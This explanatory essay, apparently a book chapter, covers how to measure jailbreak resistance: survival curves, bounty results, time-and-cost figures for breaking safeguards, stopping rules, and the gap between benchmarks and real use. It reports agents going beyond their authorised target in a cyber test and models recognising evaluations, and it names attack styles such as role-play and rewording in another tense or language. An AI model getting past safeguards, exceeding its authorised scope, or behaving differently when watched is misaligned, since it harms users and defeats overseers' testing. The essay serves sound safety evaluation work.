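Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used survival analysis, the branch of statistics medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They tested AI agents, language models that can use tools, on 44 harmful scenarios. Each scenario came in four wordings, making 176 test items. For each item, an attacking program tried up to ten strategies in turn, with up to ten messages per strategy, and stopped at the first success. If the first two strategies failed and the third worked, the time to first failure was three.

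An item that survived all ten strategies has no recorded time to failure. An 11th strategy might have worked, or perhaps none would have. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that testing ended before a failure. Leaving out censored runs, or recording them as failures at ten, would make the agent look weaker than it is.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored runs for as long as they lasted. At each time when a failure occurs, the tester divides the number of failures by the number of runs still going, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies the answers together:

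survival = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of failures at that time and n is the number of runs still going. The discovery curve is 1 minus survival. It shows the share of runs that have ended in a failure, whereas the discovery curves described earlier show the number of distinct failures.

Suppose ten testers attack the same chatbot separately. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 12 hours. Three others give up, one after 4 hours and two after 8, and the remaining four stop at 20 hours without success.

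| Hour | Testers still working | Successes | Survival | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79 | 21% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 0.79 × 4/5 = 0.63 | 37% |

An estimated 37% of such testers would succeed within 20 hours. Dividing three successes by ten testers gives 30%, but this treats the three who gave up early as if they had worked the full 20 hours. The 37% estimate assumes that the testers who gave up would have been as likely to succeed as those who carried on. If testers tend to quit when stuck, the estimate will be too high.

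In Talokar and colleagues' experiment, every unbroken item had the same limit of ten strategies, so the curve is just the share of items broken so far. They summarise it with restricted mean jailbreak discovery, which is the sum of the curve's heights at each of the ten strategies. Suppose two agents each fail on half the items. If the first agent's failures all come at the first strategy, its figure is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the second agent's all come at the tenth, its figure is 0.5. The mean is "restricted" because it ignores anything that might happen after the tenth strategy.

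The table shows the share of items broken within ten strategies, averaged over the versions with and without hints about the agent's tools. It also shows how much of the harmful task each agent completed, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Items broken | Task completed: one request | Five strategies | Ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
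| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash completed more of the harmful tasks than any other agent when the attacker made a single request, but it ranked third when the attacker could keep trying. For every agent, the last five strategies added only three to five points. The attacking program may have been running out of effective strategies, so a better attacker might have gained more. The margins of error are also less certain than they would be with 176 independent items, because four wordings of the same scenario are not independent trials.

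### The hazard

The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. When testers measure time in hours, the hazard is a rate per hour.

Talokar and colleagues used hazards to compare attacks in seven languages. Their model gives each scenario its own baseline hazard and estimates how much each language multiplies it. For Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English, with 95% confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. Qwen3-Next seems to have had a lower hazard in Telugu mainly because it used its tools badly and failed to finish the harmful task, not because it was more cautious. A long time to failure can therefore reflect incompetence, and the next version of the agent may be more competent.

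### Lower bounds for a new prompt

A discovery curve describes a whole test set, but a developer may want a figure for a single new prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates a lower bound, such as "at least 50", on how many responses a model will produce to a given prompt before one is unsafe.

The method builds on conformal prediction. In outline, the tester predicts a bound for each prompt in a calibration set, checks how often the model failed before its bound, and lowers the bounds until at most, say, 10% are wrong. The bound for a new prompt from the same source then holds with about 90% probability, whatever the shape of the distribution.

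Censoring makes this harder, because if the tester stops after 40 safe responses, nobody knows whether a bound of 50 was correct. In a clinical trial, researchers can't control when patients drop out, but a red team can decide how many responses to sample for each prompt. The paper uses this freedom to get more precise bounds from the same budget.

Feldman and Romano extended this approach to conversations in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), which gives valid lower bounds on the time to failure and adjusts the budget as testing proceeds. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), which cites their work, also updates the bound and the choice of which runs to continue while the test is under way.

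The guarantee is an average over prompts, so the bounds could be right for nearly all ordinary prompts and wrong for most of the dangerous ones. It also holds only if the attacker stays the same, so a bound calibrated on one attack program may not hold for a better one.

### How long experts have needed

The largest published test of a single safeguard is Anthropic's bounty programme for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users send and what the main model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

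The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, no participant answered more than six questions.

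This result has several qualifications. The classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product almost unusable. Participants earned the payment for a question once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to go further. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to an error in how they had deployed the system and didn't count it against the classifiers, although such an error would be just as useful to a real attacker.

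In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week. By the company's count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red teaming on the next generation of the system, which refuses far fewer harmless requests. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

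The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to break a system's safeguards. In tests for biological misuse on two systems released six months apart, the first took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, and the second took more than seven hours and required a new one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives a similar contrast between subjects, with five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, more recently broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That attack obtained hacking advice, so the time isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology.

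Each of these times comes from a single successful search, so it depends heavily on luck. If two systems had the same constant hazard, their times would differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The institute's explanation, that a known method worked on one system but not the other, is better evidence of improvement than the ratio alone.

The newest comparison across companies measures effort in money. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against four models in July 2026. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as explosives or hacking. The average cost of finding one was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the research group's summary, *Introducing the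 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for those models. These figures are for an attacker who already has the group's software, and the group did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

### What 3,000 clean hours support

Suppose that a system withstands 3,000 hours of attack and that the hazard is constant at λ per hour. The chance of no break in t hours is e^(−λt). As with the rule of three, setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

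e^(−3,000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/3,000, or one break per 1,000 hours

The developer can therefore claim an average time to failure of at least 1,000 hours, not 3,000. Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours gives a limit of one break per 1,576 hours, and the 1,700-hour test of the later system gives a limit of one per 567 hours. A shorter clean test always supports a weaker claim, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the later system is weaker.

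At a hazard of one break per 1,000 hours, an attacker who works for 40 hours has a 4% chance of success. But if 100 such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The public test found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which is also consistent with this limit because the limit allows about four in that time, though the two tests used different versions of the system.

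### Why the hazard doesn't stay constant

People get better at finding failures with practice. If Anthropic's 183 active participants had shared the work equally, each would have spent about 26 hours, so the test mainly measured the early stage of an attack, not what one person could do after 100 or 3,000 hours.

The table gives the highest chance of success consistent, at 95% confidence, with 183 clean campaigns of 26 hours each. The first column assumes a constant hazard, and the second assumes one that rises in proportion to the hours an attacker has already spent.

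| Hours one attacker spends | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 6% | 22% |
| 200 | 12% | 62% |
| 500 | 27% | 99.8% |

The test results can't show which column is right, because the two agree about the only length of campaign that anyone tried.

Some direct evidence suggests that attackers gain from persistence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a study of attacks on AI agents, automated attackers that could learn from earlier responses succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. However, a constant 1% chance per round would produce a 14% success rate over 15 rounds, so most of the increase could come from repetition alone.

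Skill makes a clearer difference. Against Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found that about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three in four of the 500 combinations that experts guided. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about one in 56 and nearly one in two. An hour of an expert's time is therefore not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's, and a total that adds them together is hard to interpret.

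Attackers also share what they find. The first attacker may need hundreds of hours to find a method, but once it is public, the next needs only the time it takes to copy it. The institute's 10-minute result shows what an attacker can do with someone else's work. Large public competitions, in which many attackers test many systems, can also spread methods if the organisers publish the results.

When attacks are automated, the hours a person works no longer indicate how many queries they send. One person can supervise a program that holds hundreds of conversations at once, and the UK institute's team already uses software to send thousands of queries. A limit of one break per 1,000 hours of typing doesn't apply to someone using such software. Money or computation is a better measure for automated attacks, but prices change, and a company may close an attacker's account long before the budget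 runs out.

The average hazard can also fall when the system has not changed, because the easy items break first, as with repeated attempts at a list of requests. A tester who saw only the average might conclude that the system was becoming harder to break, although each remaining item is as easy to break as before.

### Stopping when the effort exceeds an attacker's budget

Under this approach, the developer first describes the attacker under consideration, for example a skilled amateur with 40 hours. Testing ends when the system has withstood more effort than that attacker could make. If the system fails sooner, the developer repairs it and starts counting effort from zero again.

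Taken literally, the rule allows a developer to stop after one clean campaign of 40 hours. But one clean campaign is a single trial, which leaves an upper limit of 95% on such an attacker's chance of success. Ten independent clean campaigns lower the limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%. Those 59 campaigns take 2,360 hours, almost the same as the roughly 2,340 hours given by the constant-hazard formula. But they don't require the hazard to be constant, because each campaign covers the attacker's whole budget. A developer who divided the same hours among 590 people with four hours each would have to assume that the hazard stays constant after the fourth hour.

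The testers must also be at least as skilled as the attacker and have the same information and tools. Some differences make the test harder on the system than a real attack would be. For example, Anthropic told its participants how the system was built and which of their answers had met the standard. A real attacker wouldn't learn these things so easily.

The rule soon becomes impractical when the attackers are well funded. A team of ten working for a year has about 20,000 hours, so 59 campaigns of that size would take nearly 1.2 million. A developer could instead run fewer campaigns and accept a much higher limit, or assume a hazard that no test of that length has measured.

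Any such result also needs a date, because better attack programs can let attackers do more with the same hours or money. A system that withstood 40 hours of expert work last year may not withstand 40 hours now.

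## The view that testing never shows absence and should stop on cost

Upper limits, estimates of undetected failures, forecasts and times to first failure all use a finite test to estimate the remaining risk. Some testers doubt that such an estimate holds outside the test that produced it. They see red teaming as a way to find failures for developers to fix, and would stop when finding the next one costs more than it is worth.

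### Dijkstra's multiplier

The slogan for this view comes from the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that people can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence".

The remark followed from an example about a computer at Dijkstra's university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers (up to about 134 million each). There are 2^54 such multiplications, and trying them all at tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed it to get every one right. Testers could only try a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

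A chatbot has far more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts that are 100 fragments long. The chatbot may also respond differently the next time it gets a prompt that testers have already tried.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark is an exaggeration. Testing can prove a program correct if the program has a finite set of inputs and testers try them all. A company could test a chatbot this way if it let customers choose only from a menu of 200 questions and fixed the model's answer to each. Most chatbots accept any text, so testers can't try every input.

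Dijkstra's own remedy was to stop treating the machine as a black box and to structure programs so that programmers could prove them correct. That is hard to do for a large language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from steps a programmer wrote. Its developers therefore still depend heavily on sampling.

### Work without an end

Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar position from experience at Microsoft. They think it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training a model to refuse therefore makes failures harder to cause but doesn't remove them. What counts as a failure also changes, because societies revise their rules and new abilities bring new harms.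 In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software and built a working demo of an automated phone scammer.

Like Ehghaghi and colleagues, they aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth, and recommend repeated rounds of red teaming and repair. They expect engineers to largely contain today's attacks but not eliminate them, as happened with the buffer overflow, a software flaw common in the early 2000s.

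Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) are more critical in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which reviews the research literature and six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bing Chat. They accept that red teaming is useful and that companies may do it well in private, but they say that presenting it as the answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

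In one of the six exercises Feffer and colleagues examined, testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful responses were easy to get there. Areas that are harder to attack may have gone untested, so the number of failures found depended on the time limit as well as the system. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports, so their findings don't cover what companies kept to themselves.

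They propose questions for anyone running such an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers have the same resources as a real attacker, and how much time and money the work took.

### Why a clean result doesn't carry over to other prompts

Kaur formalizes the problem. Let Q be the distribution from which testers draw their prompts, and P the distribution of prompts that the system receives in use. Let h(x) be 1 if prompt x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. A clean result puts an upper limit on E_Q[h], the average of h under Q, but not on E_P[h], because the failures may lie in a region that is very rare under Q and very common under P.

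Suppose a chatbot fails in every conversation of more than 50 messages and in no others. Only 1 in 10,000 test conversations is that long, but 30% of real ones are. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. That limit is correct for the test distribution Q, where the true rate is 0.01%, but the rate in real use is 30%.

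To say anything about P, the tester has to add an assumption that links the two distributions. One possible assumption is that no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test. Then:

E_P[h] ≤ k × E_Q[h]

If k is 10, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. In the example, k would have to be 3,000, which puts the limit far above 100% and makes it uninformative.

Another approach is to estimate how much of real use the test leaves out. If 5% of real prompts are of a kind that testers never tried, and the test represents the other 95% well, the worst case is that all of the untested 5% fail:

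0.95 × 0.3% + 5% ≈ 5.3%

More queries from the same source can reduce the 0.3% but not the 5%. At that point, a tester would learn more from a few prompts of the missing kind than from another 10,000 of the kind already tested.

A clean result can't supply k or the 5%. Both have to come from knowledge of how people use the system.

### Benchmark prompts and 9,089 real queries

Kaur also measured how much two common benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared the 520 prompts in AdvBench and the 400 in HarmBench, a similar set, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One comparison used the texts' words and phrases, and the other used a neural network's representation of their meaning.

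| Average similarity | By words and phrases | By neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

On both measures, benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the user queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from ordinary use, so a tester who runs both can't assume that together they represent ordinary use.

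These figures leave open the most important comparison, which is between benchmark prompts and real attacks. LMSYS-Chat-1M mainly shows what ordinary users type, but systems in use also receive deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

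Similar wording is also only a rough guide to failure, because prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, while prompts that differ by one word may get opposite responses. The comparison shows that testers need to defend the assumption linking Q and P, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false.

Ordinary users can also cause failures by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than an attacker getting the same response on purpose, yet most research assumes an attacker. Their team has tested how chatbots respond to people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves. Finding no failures on a list of criminal requests is weak evidence of how a chatbot will handle those conversations.

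### Attackers respond to defences

Even if testers could match Q to P today, P would change, because attackers share what they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums. Suppose a service handles a million queries a day, and about one of them is a certain failing prompt. If someone posts the prompt and 1% of queries become copies of it, failures from that prompt rise from about one a day to 10,000, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

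Defences influence which prompts attackers send. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that real attackers rarely use resource-intensive methods because simple ones work. They cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled a phishing detector, where attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. If a developer blocks the simple methods, some attackers will presumably give up and others will move to methods that the original test may not have covered.

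This last step rests on practitioners' experience and economic reasoning, not on a measurement of how quickly attackers switch. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on biological misuse also suggest that the cost of an attack has risen for some systems since Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote in January 2025.

### Fixes and new versions

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives more direct evidence that changes to a model alter what testers can find. It describes an outside test of an OpenAI model in the three weeks before its release. The product guards against biological misuse with the model's own refusals and with separate classifiers. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every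 request.

Variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout the benchmark. Testing only the complete product would therefore have revealed no problem, even though one of its two layers barely worked. A clean result for GPT-6 Astra's refusals would also have been a poor predictor of its successor's refusals.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes highlights from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the two models in November 2026. OpenAI had seen the models' resistance to jailbreaks get worse and adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse.

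A more capable model can also fail in ways that its predecessor couldn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of harmful instructions in an encoded form. A small model may be safe from them only because it can't decode them, so a clean result on such prompts no longer applies once a later version can decode them.

Repairs have similar effects. If the developer in the 1,000-query campaign fixes all 20 distinct failures without causing new ones, the failure rate should fall from 6% to about 0.8%, the estimated missing mass. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can introduce new risks. If the fixes cause a new failure on 1 query in 100, the rate will be about 1.8%, and the old counts of singletons and doubletons will not reflect the new failure.

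Sending the 60 failing prompts again is a sensible but narrow check, because the model may have learned to refuse only those wordings. Kaur distinguishes this from avoiding the harm itself, and cites published attacks that got past refusals by changing the tense or language of a request. The developer therefore needs reworded versions of the failing prompts to check each fix, as well as fresh prompts.

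### Models that recognise tests

Matching the prompts doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, because h then changes between testing and use.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

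OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and the signs that the model recognised evaluations. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo, an outside evaluator, as saying that the low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

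GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights Mowshowitz quotes from the November system card. Such signs weaken the assumption that a model behaves the same in use as in testing, though they don't prove that it behaves worse.

A simple calculation shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a model recognises a share w of test queries and never fails on those, but otherwise fails at the same rate p as in use. The test then measures p(1 − w), so 1,000 clean queries give this limit on p:

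p ≤ 0.3%/(1 − w)

The limit is 0.6% if the model recognises half the queries, 3% if it recognises 90%, and 30% if it recognises 99%. Testers can't work out that share from a clean result, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra could recognise tests without mentioning it.

More queries may not solve the problem. Kaur considers a model that infers it is under test and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. Every response then reflects that one choice, which limits what the tester can learn about the model, however many responses they collect.

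### Stopping when the next failure costs too much

If no number of clean queries can show that a system is safe in use, testers need another reason to stop. The cost rule is to continue as long as:

chance that the next query reveals a new failure × value of a new failure > cost of the query

In the 1,000-query campaign, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next query finds a new failure is 0.8%. If a query costs $2, including the judge's time, the testers can expect to pay $2/0.008, or $250, to find the next new failure. They should continue if finding it is worth more than $250 after subtracting the cost of confirming and fixing it.

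The average cost per failure is a poor guide to when to stop. The campaign has spent $2,000 on 20 failures, or $100 each, but on the typical discovery curve each new failure cost about $50 in the first quarter of the campaign and more than $200 in the last. A team that values a failure at $150 would lose about $100 on the next one, even though the average cost is still below $150.

The earlier forecast of the missing mass shows how the price should rise if testing continues in the same way.

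| Queries so far | Chance that the next query reveals a new failure | Expected cost of the next new failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | $250 |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | about $680 |
| 3,080 | 0.1% | about $2,000 |

These prices are as uncertain as the estimates behind them. Shifting the estimate by one standard error in either direction changes the $250 to about $170 or $500. The judge's mistakes also raise the price. If half of the apparent new failures are false alarms, each real one costs $500 instead of $250.

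### Severity

A single value for all failures hides large differences. Suppose 18 of the 20 failures were minor, worth $50 each to find, and two were serious, worth $5,000 each. The average is $545, so the team should continue if it expects the same mix among the failures it hasn't found. This decision depends almost entirely on the two serious failures, because without them the average would be $50 and the team should already have stopped.

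The undiscovered failures may also include a different mix of types than the ones already found. If testers have stayed in areas where failures are easy to find, as in the exercise that Feffer and colleagues describe, the failures they have found don't represent the remaining ones well.

A team that has found no serious failures has a harder time deciding when to stop. At $2 a query, searching for failures worth $5,000 each pays as long as each query has a better than 1 in 2,500 chance of finding one. By the rule of three, the team needs 7,500 queries without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower. Those queries cost $15,000, three times the value of finding one serious failure.

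If a query costs c and finding a failure is worth V, the search stops paying for itself when the chance of a failure per query falls below c/V. Showing that the chance is that low takes about 3V/c queries without a failure, which cost about 3V in total, whatever the values of c and V. For a failure worth $10 million, that is about $30 million. Most teams will stop much earlier, so for the worst failures they are relying on a judgment about how likely such failures are, which the test alone can't support.

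The value also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The developer pays for the queries, but other people may suffer much of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will set V too low and stop too soon.

### Looking only one step ahead

The cost rule compares the price of one query with the value of what it may find. This comparison is enough to decide when to stop if the testers know the chance of a new failure and that chance can only fall, as it does when prompts come independently from one fixed source and the system doesn't change. Under those conditions, the testers can stop at the first query that isn't worth its price, because no later query will be worth it either.

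Red teamers can also change their methods, in which case the rule can make them stop too early. Suppose a team values each new failure at $200 and thinks a new kind of attack has a 10% chance of working. If it works, each of the next 560 queries has a 5% chance of revealing a new failure. If not, none will. The first query therefore has a 0.5% chance of revealing a new failure, which gives it an expected value of $1. Since the query costs $2, the team would not run it under the rule.

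A trial of 60 queries is still a good investment. It costs $120 and should find failures worth $60 on average, an expected loss of $60. But if the idea works, the trial has a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, and the team can then run the other 500 queries at an expected profit of $8 each. The idea has only a 10% chance of working, so this adds about $380 on average. The whole plan is therefore worth about $320, even though the first query alone would lose money on average.

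A team can avoid this error by judging plans instead of single queries. It would list the methods it hasn't tried, estimate what a short trial of each might lead to, and stop only if none is worth the cost. These estimates are guesses, and a team that is too optimistic about its next idea will never stop.

### What a limited claim can still support

The cost rule still depends on how the testers' queries (Q) differ from users' queries (P). The chance of finding a new failure depends only on Q, but the value of finding it depends on P. Suppose users send a million queries a day, and a failure that appears in 1 of 1,000 test queries causes $1 of harm each time it happens in use. If users trigger it at the same rate as testers, it will cause $365,000 of harm in a year. If they trigger it once in 10 million queries, it will cause about $37. A team that refuses to make any assumption about P can't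 tell whether the failure is worth spending $250 to find.

The rule also doesn't determine whether to release the system. A team may stop because more queries are too expensive, even though the evidence of safety is still weak. In Kaur's example, releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A developer who still thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe when the money runs out should therefore delay the release or look for other kinds of evidence.

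Kaur accepts that a clean result needs a linking assumption but calls it an overcorrection to conclude that safety benchmarks are worthless. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support the claim and to have a plan published in advance.

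The equivalent for a chatbot is a claim limited to stated conditions. A developer might state that 1,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's customer messages produced no failures in the current version, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate for messages of that kind. This could justify keeping the service open to the same customers for another month, if the model behaves the same in testing as in use and its users don't change much. It wouldn't justify opening the service to the public, because some of the new users will attack it.

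Comparing versions requires a weaker assumption. SecureBio didn't have to know how often real users would ask about evading screening. The early variant almost never refused requests on a benchmark that earlier models had handled better, and that was enough reason for OpenAI to change the model before release.

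## How quickly new failures become scarce

The cost rule depends on how fast the cost of finding the next failure rises. Researchers have measured this in ordinary software, in bug bounties and, less directly, in public contests where people attack AI systems. Some of their curves bend sharply and others stay almost straight, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### What each doubling adds

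A simple way to describe a discovery curve is to ask what happens each time testers double the total number of queries.

| Shape of the curve | New failures from each doubling | Yield after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Twice as many as the last doubling | Unchanged |
| Power law (n^0.6) | About 1.5 times as many | Down by about a quarter |
| Logarithmic | The same number | Down by half |
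| Levelling off | Eventually almost none | Eventually close to zero |

The 1,000-query campaign is close to logarithmic. Its typical curve reaches about 10 distinct failures after 250 queries, 15 after 500 and 20 after 1,000, so the last two doublings each added about five. If b is the number that each doubling adds, then:

failures found ≈ constant + b × log₂ n, so yield ≈ 1.44b/n

When b is 5 and n is 1,000, the yield is about 0.7%, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 0.8%. On this curve, the total number of queries must grow by about 15% to find each new failure. Finding the next failure takes about 150 more queries after the first 1,000, and about 1,500 more after the first 10,000. At $2 a query, the cost of finding the next failure rises from about $300 to about $3,000.

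### The exponential cost of new bugs

The most thorough measurements come from fuzzing. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs. In one group of 25, each program contained a known vulnerability, so the researchers could count vulnerabilities as well as measure how much code the fuzzers reached.

What a tester would gain from more machines was estimated by rescaling the recorded times, without running the extra machines. Anything one machine found in 32 minutes counted as something four machines would find in eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, which makes the results optimistic.

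Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of vulnerabilities, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained about 97% of the variation. Finding each additional vulnerability in the same time therefore required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. Adding machines helped much more with finding the same vulnerabilities faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to find what one machine had found in five hours and 40 minutes.

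Böhme and Falk illustrate the difference with a hypothetical company that finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines. It switches to 2.5 million machines, finds five critical bugs in the next month and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. (They put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds a bug at about 15% or less. That seems too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase means about 0.75 bugs per doubling.)

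If a failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance (p) of appearing in each query, testers have a 10% chance of seeing it within 100 queries, 63% within 1,000 and over 99.99% within 10,000. Most of this increase happens when the number of queries is close to 1/p. If a system has as many failures with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on for each further halving, testers can expect to find about the same number of new failures each time they double the total number of queries.

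Böhme and Falk reproduced the logarithmic curve in simulations with 1,000 failures spread out in this way. They point out that the rule doesn't hold if all failures are equally likely or if there is only one. Their mathematical model is only a partial explanation, because it describes fuzzers that don't learn from earlier inputs, and the fuzzers they tested do.

Results varied by program. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines would have reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight machines. For libxml2, the curve unexpectedly steepened, and when the researchers extended the run to three months, it showed two straight stretches. A forecast based only on the first stretch would have missed the steepening.

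Security practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format can reach code that random changes would almost never reach. The effort needed to find new bugs therefore grows exponentially while testers keep using the same method, and that growth starts over when they switch to a better one.

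### An early human dataset

The first large study of people red teaming language models shows who finds failures, but not how quickly new failures become scarce. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers on Anthropic's models. In each attack, a worker conversed with the model to try to make it say something harmful, then rated the attempt from 0 to 4. Workers reported success about 35% of the time.

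The researchers compared three sizes of model, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- A plain language model and the same model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless were about equally easy to attack.
- A model that wrote 16 responses and showed only the two that a second model scored as least harmful was the hardest to attack, partly because it tended to be evasive.
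- A model trained on human feedback became harder to attack as it grew, according to automated harmlessness scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

About 50 workers produced around 80% of the attacks, and some were much better than others at getting harmful responses. Workers were paid per set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insult beginning with a certain letter, changing only the target and the letter. Such attacks can keep the success rate high without revealing anything new.

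Ganguli and colleagues grouped the attacks by topic but didn't plot distinct failures against attempts. They noticed that no worker had asked for harmful code, even though the models had learned from computer code. They also informally attacked their own models and succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the dataset. A few new testers could therefore still find new failures after nearly 39,000 attacks.

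### Competitions with a steady success rate

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has since run much larger competitions on AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as persuading a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts, about one in 29, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour targeted.

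Most of these successes were repeats under any coarse definition of a distinct failure. If each pairing of a model with a scenario counts as one failure, participants could find at most 22 × 44 = 968, less than 2% of the number of successes. A finer definition would raise that maximum.

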